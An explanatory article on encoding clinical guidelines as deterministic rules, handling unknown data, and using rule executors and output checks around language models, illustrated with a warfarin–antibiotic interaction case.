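Clinical Quality Language (CQL) is HL7's newer language, and hospitals usually run it on FHIR data. HL7's *Clinical Quality Language Release 1* describes its statements as questions about patient data. A file, or library, names its value sets and then defines expressions that other libraries can reuse. The central question in the warfarin rule could look like this:

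```
define "Warfarin on list":
  exists ([MedicationRequest: "Warfarin products"] M
          where M.status = 'active')
```

CQL has no equivalent of the evoke slot. A separate standard, CDS Hooks, lets the record system call a decision-support service at set moments, such as when a clinician opens a patient's record. CQL's advantage is that the same definition can be used for both alerts and year-end quality reports. It doesn't fix problems in the underlying data. MITRE's *Clinical Quality Language (CQL)* advises users to check whether the FHIR data they need are available, complete and consistently coded, and to expect differences between sites.

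Any of these languages can implement a decision table, in which each row lists a combination of conditions and the action that follows. A clinician can look for missing combinations without reading code. Malone and colleagues' advice on warfarin has this form. Row order matters when several rows fit the same patient. In *More Reasoning Is Not Always Better*, one rule executor uses a lung-cancer table that places the row for patients whose cancer has progressed after treatment above the broader row for first treatment. This is because the broader row would match all of those patients if it came first.

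CQL is the most active of these languages. Release 1 is a full standard, and HL7's *Clinical Quality Language Specification* is now at version 2.0, which is for trial use. Arden Syntax still has a working group and commercial support. Its version 3.0 was published as a trial standard, with a 24-month comment period that ended in October 2025. Recent papers mention PROforma mostly as a forerunner. Hospital staff configure many rules in the record vendor's own tools rather than in any of these languages, which makes the rules hard to move to another system.

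### True, false and unknown

Suppose the 74-year-old woman arrives at night and nobody has yet asked about her medicines, so her drug list is empty. The doctor orders trimethoprim-sulfamethoxazole, and a simple program searches the list for warfarin, doesn't find it and lets the order through. The program treats the absence of warfarin from the list as proof that she doesn't take it, but the absence is evidence of that only if someone has checked the list.

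| What the record contains | Taking warfarin? | What happens to the order |
|---|---|---|
| Warfarin is active on the list | True | Hold for a pharmacist |
| No warfarin, and a nurse confirmed the list today | False | Allow |
| No warfarin, and nobody has confirmed the list | Unknown | Hold and ask |
| The list fails to load | Unknown | Hold and ask |
| A note from last year mentions warfarin, and nobody has confirmed the list | Unknown | Hold and ask |

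Both Arden Syntax and CQL represent missing information as null and use three-valued logic, in which a condition can be true, false or unknown. For example, comparing a missing INR with 3 gives unknown. Joining an unknown condition to another with "and" gives false if the other is false, and joining them with "or" gives true if the other is true. In all other cases, the result is unknown.

The warfarin order needs a hold if the patient takes warfarin and no pharmacist has approved the combination. If a pharmacist has approved it, the condition is false whether or not the patient takes warfarin, so the missing drug list doesn't matter. If no pharmacist has approved it and nobody has checked the list, the condition is unknown.

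Even in a language with three-valued logic, a rule can treat missing information as a "no". The CQL expression above searches for active warfarin orders and tests whether it found any. If the search returns nothing, the answer is false, not null, whether a nurse confirmed the list an hour ago or nobody has ever opened it. To get "unknown", the rule also has to fetch the time when staff last confirmed the list. An "if" statement can cause the same error. In both languages, an unknown condition skips the "then" part, so "if taking warfarin then hold, else allow" allows the order when the answer is unknown. The pseudocode therefore gives unknown its own line.

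Other methods treat any fact that isn't present as false. Gupta and colleagues wrote their rules in one of these, answer set programming, where a solver works out what follows from stated facts and logical rules. The team warns that hospital records are often incomplete, and that real use would require distinguishing facts that are absent, unknown or explicitly ruled out.

*PathWISE* (Abioye, Khan and colleagues, 2026) converts cancer referral flowcharts from the UK's National Health Service (NHS) into CQL. Where the system can't compute a condition, it inserts "false" so that the code still compiles. Each route through a flowchart is a chain of conditions joined by "and", so one "false" placeholder prevents every patient from matching that route. The system is also designed to show the uncomputed condition to the clinician for review. If someone reused the code without that display, the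 rule would never fire and clinicians would get no warning.

The rule holds the order instead of letting it through with a note because, if the woman does take warfarin, her bleeding risk may peak a week later, when she is at home. Answering a question takes the doctor a few seconds, and the answer can be added to the drug list so that other rules don't trigger the same question. If nobody knows the answer, a pharmacist can call the family or her usual pharmacy. Whether to hold an order depends on how the harm of delay compares with the harm of going ahead. Treatment for an uncomplicated urinary infection can usually wait for a phone call, but treatment for septic shock can't. A rule that only suggests a vaccination can be skipped when its data are missing.

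Holding orders when data is unknown also disrupts care across a hospital. If half the drug lists are unconfirmed when doctors write their first orders, the warfarin rule will interrupt the treatment of many people who have never taken warfarin. The remedy is to confirm the lists earlier, because changing "unknown" to "false" would end the interruptions but also remove the rule's protection for patients whose lists are unconfirmed.

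### Rules for giving no recommendation

Gárate and colleagues build the same caution into a whole system for choosing antibiotics before the laboratory has identified the bacterium. Their design outputs either a class of antibiotic or an explicit abstention, with no ranking, confidence score, or default drug.

The program first checks whether the required information is complete and consistent, and abstains if it isn't. Clinical rules then identify candidate antibiotic classes. A separate set of governance rules can reject a candidate, for example because a narrower antibiotic would be enough or because nobody has justified a broader one. Because the two sets are separate, a hospital can revise its choice of drugs without changing the conditions under which the system must abstain.

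Every abstention has one of five reasons: missing inputs, a risk the rules can't assess, conflicting signals, an explicit exclusion, or "conservative ambiguity", meaning that some doubt remains although the other conditions allow a recommendation. The reason determines the follow-up, such as asking the patient about a missing drug list or checking the rules when signals conflict. Conservative ambiguity is the weakest category, because a deterministic program can't detect leftover doubt unless someone has defined it as a testable condition.

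Exclusion rules specify the patients for whom the system must not give a recommendation. A hospital might exclude pregnant patients from an antibiotic tool written for other adults. When the patient is pregnant, the program then abstains and reports the exclusion as the reason, instead of applying its ordinary rules and producing an answer that looks normal.

Gárate and colleagues propose testing such a system on a fixed set of invented cases. Each case tests one mechanism and has an expected result written down beforehand. For the warfarin rule, one case would have warfarin on a confirmed list, another would have an unconfirmed list, and a third would have a pharmacist's approval. The main measure is the share of cases in which the output matches the expected result. They would also track how often the system makes a recommendation and which reasons it gives for abstaining. They report no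 scores in the paper.

Invented test cases can show that the code does what its specification requires, that each abstention happens for the right reason, and that repeated runs give the same result, but not that the specification is good medicine. If the people writing the rule wrongly believe that warfarin stops acting after one day, they will write that into both the rule and the expected results, and every case will pass. Invented cases also have tidy data, so they don't show how often real patients would trigger an abstention, or whether anyone would be better off. Gárate and colleagues call this kind of check necessary but not sufficient for clinical use.

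### Conflicts, priority and versions

Rules that make sense individually can conflict. Doctors give trimethoprim-sulfamethoxazole to some people with advanced HIV to prevent a form of pneumonia, and a hospital might have a rule that requires it. If such a patient also takes warfarin, one rule requires the drug and the other holds the order.

The hospital has to decide which rule prevails when two rules call for different actions, because running them in a fixed order doesn't settle this. Arden Syntax has an optional priority slot, but it controls which module runs first when several start at once. A workable default is that the stricter action takes precedence (a block over a hold, a hold over a warning) and the person who reviews the order sees both rules. The pharmacist can then approve the combination for the HIV patient and arrange closer INR checks. An exception should lift only the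 rule it belongs to. If the patient also had a recorded allergy to the antibiotic, approving the warfarin combination must leave the allergy block in place.

Software can find some conflicts between rules before they affect a patient. In answer set programming, a programmer can write constraints that forbid certain statements from being true together. With a constraint that no drug may be both required and forbidden, the solver finds no valid solution for a test patient who triggers one rule requiring a drug and another forbidding it. Contradictions can also come from the source document. Abioye and colleagues' system and a separate NHS England review both found contradictory thresholds for a stool test in the same bowel-cancer pathway. A programmer shouldn't choose between the two thresholds, because only the pathway's owners can say which they meant.

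Rules also change over time, and the languages handle this differently. In Arden Syntax, a call to a module uses the latest version number when several modules share a name and institution, according to training material from Medexter, an Austrian company that works with the language. A CQL library can specify the exact version of another library it needs. Using the latest version brings in corrections automatically, but also new mistakes. A fixed version keeps behaving as it did when staff tested it, including any errors, until someone changes the reference. The value sets need versions as well. If the pharmacy begins to stock a new brand of warfarin and nobody adds its code, the rule can silently fail to fire for patients on that brand, even though its text hasn't changed.

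A rule with an expiry date should specify what happens on that date. A temporary rule for a drug shortage should turn off automatically. The warfarin rule should keep running past its review date and send reminders to its owner, because the danger remains even if the review is late. The pseudocode therefore has a "review by" date and no end date.

### Rules drafted by language models

Writing rules this way is slow. Abioye and colleagues mention an earlier project in which specialists had to write 296 rules together. In *Large language models and conditional rules in clinical decision support systems*, Sivasothy, Bingham and colleagues (2026) say it is expensive because developers must go back and forth repeatedly with clinicians, whose main job is looking after patients. Language models can write a first draft in minutes, and because the draft is code, people can inspect and test it before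 it affects anyone.

Gupta and colleagues used Claude Opus 4.5 to convert cancer guidelines into code. The guidelines came from NICE, the body that writes clinical guidance for England and Wales. The model first listed the medical terms in the text, then the relations between them, and then wrote the rules. This produced 40 rules for pancreatic cancer and 56 for lung cancer. Three clinicians independently judged every rule, with the original sentence, the code and a plain-English version of the code in front of them.

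They found most of the rules correct. The usual fault was an omission from a rule that otherwise looked right. For instance, the model dropped the word "urgent", or wrote that a patient needed surveillance without saying for what. It also couldn't represent "before draining the bile duct" as a step in a sequence. It invented content only once in the pancreatic rules, when it changed an ordinary CT scan to a "pancreatic protocol CT". The same kind of omission could remove "unless a pharmacist has approved the combination" from the warfarin rule. The code would still work, but it would enforce a ban that the hospital never chose.

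The team then ran the pancreatic rules on 20 written patient cases. About 89% of the recommendations the program produced were right, but it produced only about 77% of those it should have. Most of these errors came from the model that turned each patient's description into facts, not from the rules. The cases activated only about 64% of the rules, so the rest went untested. Gupta and colleagues say the system isn't ready for direct clinical use and that expert review will remain necessary.

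Abioye and colleagues found that code can compile and still have incomplete or ambiguous logic. They tried three combinations of models on five NHS pathways, producing 15 CQL libraries. The official compiler checked each draft, and the model repaired whatever the compiler rejected. All 15 libraries compiled after at most two rounds. Yet only 89 of the 182 flowchart boxes (48.9%) passed an audit for complete and unambiguous logic in the best combination, and only 6% passed in the worst.

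Much of the difficulty was in the flowcharts. Of the 544 problems the system reported, 431 were ambiguous content, though these totals count the same five pathways three times. One box referred to patients at "high risk of lung cancer" without giving a threshold. In the lung pathway, red boxes marked deadlines at day 28 and day 49 that no written rule explained. No model can recover a threshold that was never set, so clinicians have to answer these questions.

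The system's reading of the flowcharts was also less settled than the deterministic steps after it. The paper gives 234 routes through the lung pathway in one place and 454 in another, while NHS England's reviewers, who count routes differently, found 159. When the researchers ran one set of libraries on 25 invented patients, 18 received the expected recommendation. For the other seven, the system produced cards asking a clinician to review specific conditions. This is safer than giving a wrong recommendation, but the clinician still has to make the decision.

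The compiler can also accept a wrong value set identifier if its format is right, because CQL doesn't interpret these identifiers, according to HL7's guide. Abioye and colleagues say that an invented medical code would cause a compile error, but their dictionary of approved codes is a better protection. The model must copy codes from it exactly and, where there is no match, insert a marker for a person to supply one. The rule code in *More Reasoning Is Not Always Better* was drafted by the newer GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5. It also went through audits, example tests and review by the researchers, who say that this doesn't amount to independent clinical validation.

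### Errors that the code enforces

A wrongly coded rule runs as reliably as a correct one. If someone types "7 hours" instead of "7 days" in the warfarin rule, the code still compiles and passes the obvious test, in which warfarin is active on the patient's list. But any patient who took her last tablet yesterday gets the antibiotic without a hold, and the audit log records that she was not taking warfarin.

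A mistake in the coded rule will recur until someone finds it, whereas a model that misreads one such case may get the next one right. Correcting the rule once then fixes it for everyone. A pharmacist who didn't write the rule has the best chance of finding the mistake early, by comparing the code with the original sentence, including the units, the code lists and the line for unknown values. The pharmacist can recognize that seven hours is wrong for warfarin, an error that neither the compiler nor the rule executor can detect.

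## Letting rules decide before the model writes

Once the warfarin rule exists as tested code, a hospital can run it before the model recommends anything. The model first extracts the patient's facts from the record. A rule executor then applies the coded rules to those facts to compute the permitted options, and the model writes an answer limited to those options. The model no longer chooses which branch of a guideline to follow, a choice it gets wrong when it advises INR monitoring for a patient who could have had another antibiotic.

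*More Reasoning Is Not Always Better*, a preprint from October 2026, tests MedDEx, a system of this kind. The preprint doesn't discuss warfarin, so applying its equations to the woman with the urinary infection is only an illustration.

### The equations and the warfarin patient

MedDEx stores each guideline as a rule pack, B = (P, F, G). P is the list of conditions the guideline depends on. F contains rules for working out conditions that the record doesn't state directly, and it is empty if there are none. G is a decision graph, a flowchart whose branches test the conditions. Four equations describe what happens to one patient:

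```
(ŝ, e) = M(READ, x, P)       the model extracts the facts
s      = ŝ ∪ F(e)            rules work out the derived conditions
O      = R_B(s)              rules find the permitted decisions
y      = M(WRITE, x, s, G_O) the model words the answer
```

Suppose her drug list is incomplete, but a clinic letter mentions that she took Coumadin, a brand of warfarin, yesterday evening.

| Symbol | Meaning | For this patient |
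|---|---|---|
| x | The clinical record | Her notes, the clinic letter and the laboratory report |
| M | The language model, with the task READ or WRITE | The same model does both tasks |
| ŝ | Condition values that the model extracts directly | Pharmacist approval: no |
| e | Raw evidence for the derived conditions | "Coumadin", taken yesterday |
| F(e) | The derived conditions | Taking warfarin: true, because the last dose was within seven days |
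| s | The full patient state, which joins (∪) ŝ and F(e) | Taking warfarin: true. Pharmacist approval: no |
| R_B | The rule executor running rule pack B | The hospital's coded warfarin rule |
| O | The set of permitted decisions | Use another antibiotic, or ask a pharmacist to approve the combination |
| G_O | The guideline text attached to those decisions | Advice on other antibiotics and the approval procedure |
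| y | The final answer | What the doctor reads |

Each condition in ŝ has a fixed set of allowed values, such as "yes", "no" and "unknown", and the extracted value must be one of them. For derived conditions, the model supplies only the evidence. For example, it reports that the patient took Coumadin yesterday, and code decides whether that counts as taking warfarin.

The rule executor then moves through the flowchart one box at a time:

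```
v(t+1) = δ_G(v(t), s)      π = (v0, v1, ..., vT)      O = λ(vT)
```

v0 is the starting box, and v(t) is the box reached after t steps. δ_G takes the current box and the patient state and returns the next box. T is the number of steps to the last box, π is the whole route, and λ looks up the decisions attached to the last box. In the woman's case, v0 tests whether she takes warfarin. She does, so the executor moves to v1, which tests for a pharmacist's approval. There is none, so the route ends at v2, whose permitted decisions don't include prescribing trimethoprim-sulfamethoxazole straight away.

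The same patient state always produces the same route. A doctor who objects that cardiology has cleared the drug can't change the route without changing a value in s. The hospital can also store π in the audit log to see later where a bad answer went wrong. *More Reasoning Is Not Always Better* describes a patient who had had a lung tumour removed. One of two lymph nodes at the root of the lung contained cancer, but a competing system had read it as negative. Because the system recorded that reading separately, the researchers could trace the staging error to it.

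### What the MedDEx tests measured

The researchers compared MedDEx with a single prompt, guideline retrieval, and several systems that make many model calls. In one of these systems, MedAgents, several copies of a model act as specialists and discuss the case. All methods received the same guideline knowledge, and the methods in each comparison used the same model.

Two benchmarks take their correct answers from guideline flowcharts. MedGUIDE has 7,747 multiple-choice questions, and MEGA-CDP has 7,458 cases in which a system must give a route through the guideline and a conclusion.

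| Benchmark and model | MedDEx | Best other method |
|---|---|---|
| MEGA-CDP conclusion agreement, Qwen3-8B | 96.29% | 83.71% (MA-RAG) |
| MEGA-CDP conclusion agreement, Llama 3.1 8B | 92.24% | 74.97% (MA-RAG) |
| MedGUIDE accuracy, Qwen3-8B | 69.70% | 69.36% (MedAgents) |
| MedGUIDE accuracy, Llama 3.1 8B | 69.25% | 68.94% (MA-RAG) |

MA-RAG retrieves further evidence when its candidate answers disagree. It trailed MedDEx by more than 12 points on MEGA-CDP with either model, but on MedGUIDE MedDEx and the best alternative performed almost equally. The researchers explain that several options may remain on MedGUIDE after the rules have run, and the model still has to pick one. MedDEx did use fewer model calls there. With Qwen3-8B, it averaged 2.0 calls per question, compared with 20.7 for MedAgents, at nearly the same accuracy. A single prompt needed one call and scored 68.77%, so a hospital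 concerned only with this kind of question would gain little from either system.

A high MEGA-CDP score shows that a system read the case and followed the flowchart correctly. It does not show that the flowchart is good medicine, because the researchers compiled the rules from the same flowcharts that define the correct conclusions, though they did not use the test answers. The benchmark also specifies which guideline applies. Hospital software has to determine this itself, and selecting guidelines by topic can miss the warfarin rule, just as retrieval can. Interaction rules therefore need to run on every request for a drug recommendation, whatever the question is about.

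The third benchmark, LungCURE, is closer to practice. It contains 1,000 real lung cancer cases in Chinese and English, with the plan each patient's clinician wrote. Agreement with those plans was lower. When Qwen2.5-7B worked from the English records alone, MedDEx scored 57.6 out of 100 and the best alternative scored 49.2. MedDEx had the highest agreement in five of the six combinations of model and language. LCAgent, which also selects the treatment scenario by rules, did better in the sixth, Qwen3-8B in Chinese. A language model assigned these scores, but a separate count of matching drug names, which used no model, also put MedDEx first.

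The researchers then changed one part of MedDEx at a time, using Qwen2.5-7B on the English cases. Letting the model choose the treatment scenario lowered plan agreement by 4.7 points when the cancer stage was supplied. Giving the model all nine guideline scenarios to write from, instead of the one the rules had selected, lowered it by 15.7 points, so much of the benefit came from withholding guidance that didn't apply to the patient. For the woman on warfarin, this is a reason to leave the standard advice on trimethoprim-sulfamethoxazole out of the text the model writes from, rather than just add a warning to it.

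### The same rules in a prompt

An easier alternative is to give the model the facts and the written rules and let it choose. The researchers tried this with the LungCURE scenarios, giving every method the same patient state and cancer stage. From the third row on, each prompt extended the one above it.

| Who chose the scenario | Exact agreement with the clinician's plan |
|---|---|
| Model, given only the list of scenarios | 38.3% |
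| Model, also given the written rules for choosing | 59.5% |
| Model, also told to reason step by step | 58.3% |
| Model, also given nine worked examples | 35.4% |
| Rule executor | 79.9% |

Writing out the rules helped a lot, but asking for more reasoning did not, and the examples made the result much worse. Sampling five answers and taking the most common one gave 36.1%. The executor agreed with the reference scenarios 79.9% of the time. A keyword program inferred those scenarios from the clinicians' plans, so a disagreement can come from a misread fact, a clinician who departed from the guideline, or an error in the keyword program, rather than from a misapplied rule.

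The gap was mostly in patients whose cancer had spread. Their scenario depends on tests that the executor applies in a set order. The executor agreed with the clinicians' plans in 86.8% of these cases, compared with 52.1% for the best prompt. For the other patients, the figures were 73.5% and 69.4%. When the researchers scored only the broad group of scenarios, step-by-step reasoning matched the executor at 94.2%. When the model was wrong, it had usually found the right part of the guideline but chosen the wrong entry within it.

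All of these results come from three small models with seven or eight billion parameters. The researchers did not test frontier models on choosing a scenario. Those models would probably do better, so the 20-point gap may not apply to them. A hospital could check by giving its own model the same extracted facts and written rules as the executor and counting how often the two disagree. Even if they rarely disagreed, staff could inspect the executor's logic in advance but not the model's.

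### Misread facts

A rule executor accepts whatever patient state it receives. If the model overlooks the Coumadin in the clinic letter and records that the woman does not take warfarin, the executor will correctly apply the rule to the wrong patient state and permit the antibiotic.

Small error rates add up when a rule needs many facts. Suppose a rule needs ten facts, the model reads each one correctly 97% of the time, and the errors are independent. The model would then get all ten right about 74% of the time (0.97^10). At 99% accuracy per fact, that rises to about 90%. To get all ten right 99% of the time, the model would need about 99.9% accuracy on each fact. Real errors may cluster in badly written records. If so, more patients would have all ten facts right than this calculation suggests, and a few would have several errors at once.

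MedDEx's cancer staging shows the same effect. A lung cancer stage combines categories for the tumour (T), the lymph nodes (N) and distant spread (M). Using evidence that Qwen2.5-7B extracted from the English records, the system got T right in 52.5% of cases, N in 70.8% and M in 67.4%. It got all three right in 26.9% of cases, close to the roughly 25% expected if the errors were independent. Across the six combinations of model and language, MedDEx gave the exact stage in only 18% to 32% of cases, even though code did the final calculation.

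A wrong fact doesn't always change the decision, because many different stages lead to the same treatment scenario. When the model's own staging replaced the stage calculator, exact stages fell from 26.9% to 8.1%, but agreement with the clinicians' final plans fell by only 1.3 points. The form of the facts mattered more. With the same executor, exact agreement on the scenario was 67.0% when it used the full structured state, but 24.7% when it used a free-text summary and a stage predicted by the model.

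The warfarin rule needs few facts, but it depends critically on knowing whether the patient takes warfarin. If the model misses warfarin in 3% of the patients who take it, the executor will treat those patients as safe. The opposite error, recording warfarin for someone who doesn't take it, wastes a few minutes of a pharmacist's time.

Software should therefore read drug lists, allergies and laboratory values from structured fields and use the model only for notes and letters. If either source mentions warfarin, the rule can hold the order until someone checks whether the patient takes it. The hospital can also require the model to quote the sentence each value came from, so that software can check that the sentence is in the record. This catches facts the model invented, but not facts it missed, such as a mention of warfarin in a clinic letter.

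A missing fact should be given the coded rule's "unknown" value. MedDEx allows this value for some facts, such as the tumour's type, but the tested version filled in defaults for some missing values. The researchers did not test a version that abstains more strictly. A default of "not taking warfarin" would release the order for the woman whose drug list is incomplete.

The extraction step can also reintroduce clinical judgement, because on MedGUIDE and MEGA-CDP the model still decides whether a guideline condition holds for the patient. If the condition is "no suitable alternative antibiotic", a doctor who argues hard enough might get the model to wrongly record it as true, and the wrong branch of the rules would then apply. The pharmacist's approval carries the same risk unless software reads it from the pharmacists' own field.

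### Answers outside the permitted set

Even with a correct patient state, the final answer, y, can depart from the permitted decisions. MedDEx's equations limit what the model can extract and what the executor can return, but they do not limit y. In the writing step, the model receives both the permitted decisions and the whole record, x. For the woman on warfarin, x includes a laboratory report showing that trimethoprim-sulfamethoxazole (Bactrim) kills her bacterium. The executor did not permit Bactrim, but the model could still write, "I suggest a different antibiotic, although a short course of Bactrim would also be reasonable."

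A fixed template removes much of this freedom. Software writes the decision, and the model adds only an explanation. The decision might read "Trimethoprim-sulfamethoxazole: needs a pharmacist's approval because this patient takes warfarin". A separate check can search the finished text for drugs that the executor didn't permit. The explanation needs checking too, because it can weaken a correct decision, for example by saying that pharmacists always approve short courses.

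Software can also write some explanations. *More Reasoning Is Not Always Better* compared explanations built from the rules that had set each category with explanations written by the model. The same code computed the cancer stage in both cases. A language model judge scored the rule-based explanations 70.8 out of 100 and the model's own 46.5. A rule-based explanation can't invent a reason, though it can repeat a wrong fact from the extraction step. It will also sound stiff, and a doctor with a follow-up question will still need the model or a colleague.

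### Three clinical systems

Researchers have built similar systems for particular treatments, but in the three below the model still makes the recommendation.

*A deterministic large language model (LLM) framework for safe, protocol-adherent clinical decision* (Arriola-Montenegro, Thongprayoon and colleagues, 2025) describes AnemiaCare HD, which recommends doses of intravenous iron and of a drug that stimulates red blood cell production in dialysis patients. *Large Language Model–Based Clinical Decision Support for Antibiotic Selection and Dose Recommendation* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports a test of a system for hospital patients with pneumonia. Apolitical, a network for public servants, summarises a study of TDM-AID, which helps with dosing vancomycin, an antibiotic whose blood level must stay within a narrow range.

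The pneumonia study reports F1 scores, which run from 0 to 1 and combine precision (the share of recommended drugs that were correct) with recall (the share of correct drugs that the system recommended).

| System | Task and data | Who decides | Result | Main limits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MedDEx | Guideline decisions on three benchmarks | The rule executor, with the model choosing if several options remain | 96.29% agreement on MEGA-CDP with Qwen3-8B | Small models, no use in care |
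| AnemiaCare HD | Dosing for anaemia in dialysis, 600 simulated cases | The model, with rules in its prompt | 300 of 300 cases followed the protocol, against 96 of 300 with a looser prompt | No real patients, one hospital's protocol |
| Pneumonia system | Antibiotic and dose, past records of 331 patients at two hospitals | The model, with rules in its prompt | F1 for antibiotic choice of 0.811 at the first hospital and 0.861 at the second | Small test groups, no use in care |
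| TDM-AID | Vancomycin dosing, 30 past cases at one hospital | Code calculates, the model recommends | All calculations correct, but doses above a safety threshold in 17% of cases | Very few cases, no use in care |

AnemiaCare HD's results are the best evidence here against the need for a separate rule executor. Arriola-Montenegro and colleagues put the dosing protocol into the prompt of a GPT model, used the model's least random setting, and restricted its output to a template with predefined fields. The system required six inputs, such as the haemoglobin level and the current dose, and gave no recommendation if one was missing or outside its allowed range. Two kidney specialists found no departures from the protocol in 300 cases, about a third of which tested the protocol's limits or combined conflicting values.

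The improvement from 32% to 100% can't be attributed to stricter prompting alone, because the second prompt also added the full iron rules and detailed dosing rules. Without them, the model could hardly have matched the protocol exactly. The inputs were also six clean values, so the test didn't cover the extraction problem. And no failures in 300 cases is still statistically compatible with a true failure rate of about 1%.

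The published protocol also has gaps that a coded table would expose. Its rules for dosing iron cover patients with a transferrin saturation (a measure of available iron) below 20% and a ferritin (a measure of stored iron) below 200, and patients with a saturation of 20 to 29% and a ferritin of 200 to 800. They do not cover a patient with a saturation of 15% and a ferritin of 500. A programmer would have to ask the kidney specialists how to treat that patient, whereas a model can produce a plausible dose without anyone noticing that the protocol does not give one.

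Arriola-Montenegro and colleagues accept that a conventional rule engine could apply the same rules, but they argue that the language model adds readable explanations and a conversation that helps to collect missing data. MedDEx's design would keep both benefits and let code choose the dose. A different kind of software has been studied in real care for the same dialysis task. *Transforming nephrology through artificial intelligence* reports that more than 100 dialysis centres have used the Anemia Control Model, a machine-learning dosing system, since 2013. Observational studies linked it to 25% less use of the red-cell drug and 12% fewer hospital admissions, though centres that adopt such software may differ from others in other ways.

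Zhang and colleagues built their pneumonia system to use real notes, and gave the model five similar past cases, retrieved guideline passages, and rules that doctors had written on matters such as contraindications and kidney function. They compared the output with treatments that two respiratory doctors had chosen after reviewing the records. On the 70 test patients at the first hospital, the best-performing model, DeepSeek-V3, scored 0.491 without these additions and 0.811 with all of them. Removing only the rules lowered the score to 0.743, and removing only the similar cases lowered it to 0.716. With so few patients, the uncertainty ranges of the full system and the two reduced versions overlap, but all three lie above the range for the model alone.

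The rules mainly stopped the system from recommending drugs it shouldn't have. Removing them lowered precision from 0.843 to 0.748 but hardly changed recall. The rules helped more when the dose also had to match. In that case, removing them lowered the F1 score from 0.754 to 0.647.

Of the 45 errors that doctors reviewed, 43 were safe but not the best choice. The other two were potentially unsafe, and in both the system had taken too little account of the patient's liver or kidney function. The prompt included rules on liver and kidney function, and the model had seven laboratory values to apply them to. A rule executor can compare values like these with a limit before the model writes anything.

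TDM-AID used deterministic code for the vancomycin calculations, and all of them were correct in 30 adult cases from Hospital Tengku Ampuan Rahimah in Malaysia. GPT-4o, an older model, interpreted the results. According to Apolitical, two pharmacists gave it median scores of 83% for its clinical judgement and 58% for its predictions. Its advice on when to take the next blood sample failed in every case.

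The 17% of cases with doses above the safety threshold amounts to about five patients. The researchers used the threshold to screen answers during the evaluation, so it did not prevent the model from recommending those doses. If the code had also applied the limit and filled in the dose, the model could not have exceeded the limit by choosing its own number. A required field for the next sampling time would also have shown that this advice was missing.

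Correct arithmetic doesn't guarantee the right dose. Vancomycin software uses data from other patients to estimate how quickly a patient clears the drug. *Safety Monitoring of High-Risk Antibiotics Using Artificial Intelligence*, a review, reports that the software's performance varies substantially between patient groups and clinical settings. A hospital would have to test the calculation on its own patients before using it to set limits on what the model writes.

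## Checking the model's answer before anyone sees it

Even if a rule executor leaves trimethoprim-sulfamethoxazole out of the options it gives the model, the model may still suggest the drug. A hospital can catch this by running an output check on the draft before the doctor sees it. *Safeguarding large language models* (Dong, Mu and colleagues, 2025) calls this kind of software a guardrail and defines it as an algorithm that takes a model's input or output and determines whether and how to act on the risks in it.

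### From draft to verdict

An output check first parses the answer, which means turning prose into fields that a program can test, such as the drug, the dose and the type of answer. One way to do this is to have the model fill in the fields itself, next to its text. The software then tests the fields, and sometimes the text too, against its rules and reaches one of four verdicts:

- **Allow:** the doctor sees the answer.
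- **Repair:** the software sends the draft back to the model with a description of the fault.
- **Block:** the software withholds the answer and doesn't ask for another.
- **Escalate:** the software withholds the answer and passes the case to a clinician (a handoff).

Guardrails AI, a toolkit that Dong and colleagues describe, has the model repair invalid answers. A developer specifies what a valid answer looks like. When an answer fails the check, the toolkit writes a corrective prompt and the model answers again. The toolkit checks each new answer too, because a model that fixes one fault can introduce another.

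For the woman on warfarin, the corrective prompt could be "This patient takes warfarin, so trimethoprim-sulfamethoxazole needs a pharmacist's approval. Revise the answer." But the software can write that prompt only if it has a rule about drug interactions, which an output check may lack even if it has many other rules.

### Five gates

In an August 2026 preprint, Wu and colleagues tested an output check with 15 fixed rules, arranged in groups called gates. None of the rules has a learned component, so the same answer always gets the same verdict.

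The model attaches a seven-field card to every answer. The card gives the type of answer, the model's confidence, any missing information, whether the model recommends escalation, any risk flags, the tools it used, and the patient identifier it used with them.

| Gate, in order | Rules | What the rules require |
|---|---|---|
| Schema | 1 | The card is in the right format, with all seven fields |
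| Authority | 3 | The answer matches its declared type, patients don't receive treatment recommendations or diagnoses directly, and advice to seek care is explicit |
| Completeness | 4 | The model doesn't recommend treatment while reporting missing information, and it responds properly to low confidence, contradictory inputs and old data |
| Tool | 2 | The patient identifier is correct, and a treatment recommendation or diagnosis has at least one source that a tool has verified |
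| Metamorphic | 4 | The answer changes sensibly when testers alter the case |

A failure at one gate doesn't stop the later gates from running, so a single repair instruction can list every fault. If the faults call for different verdicts, block takes priority over escalate, and escalate over repair. The fifteenth rule gives the model at most two attempts at repair, after which the software escalates the case.

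If an answer has the wrong patient identifier, the system blocks it immediately and doesn't try to repair it, because an action on the wrong patient may be impossible to undo. This mistake is realistic. Wu and colleagues cite a study in which six models made 1.2 million calls to patient-record tools and often didn't notice when the patient's identity didn't match.

A hospital copying this rule should compare the identifiers before the tool request goes out, since withholding the answer later won't cancel an order the model has already placed. The software should also read the identifier from the request itself, because a model could write the correct number on the card and use a different one in the request.

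The metamorphic gate compares a model's answers to two versions of the same case. One of its rules fails a model whose answer becomes more specific after testers remove information. This is a good test before a hospital starts using a model, but in live use there is normally only one version of the patient's case, so the gate has nothing to compare.

### Results with and without a handoff

The violation rate is the share of answers that break at least one rule. Wu and colleagues first measured it with no checks, then with a handoff, in which a fixed message such as "Please consult your healthcare provider" replaced every blocked or escalated answer. Finally, they removed the handoff and scored the answers that the message would have replaced.

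The table shows the version with repair and extra prompts that guide the model back to a valid card. The last column gives the share of answers that the software allowed when the handoff was on.

| Model and cases | No checks | Checks with handoff | Checks without handoff | Answers allowed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 7B, synthetic cases | 65.0% | 2.5% | 49.5% | 51.5% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B, cases from real records | 69.5% | 2.0% | 44.0% | 56.0% |
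| Claude Sonnet 4.5, synthetic cases | 11.0% | 0.0% | 0.5% | 98.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, cases from real records | 16.0% | 0.0% | 3.5% | 95.0% |
| Llama 3.1 70B, cases from three hospitals | 24.9% | 0.0% | 4.1% | 96.0% |

With the handoff on, even the weak model looks safe, mostly because the same rules determine which answers are withheld and which count as violations. The share of allowed answers is a better indicator of whether a hospital could use the system. With Qwen, the software withheld nearly half of the answers, and clinicians would have had to handle all of those cases.

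The models differ more without the handoff because safety then depends on whether a model can correct its own answer. With repair but no extra prompts, Sonnet fixed 21 of 22 faulty synthetic answers and Qwen fixed 5 of 103. Qwen often failed to produce the valid card that the repair step needs. Wu and colleagues say they removed the handoff to isolate the effect of repair, not to model real use without clinicians.

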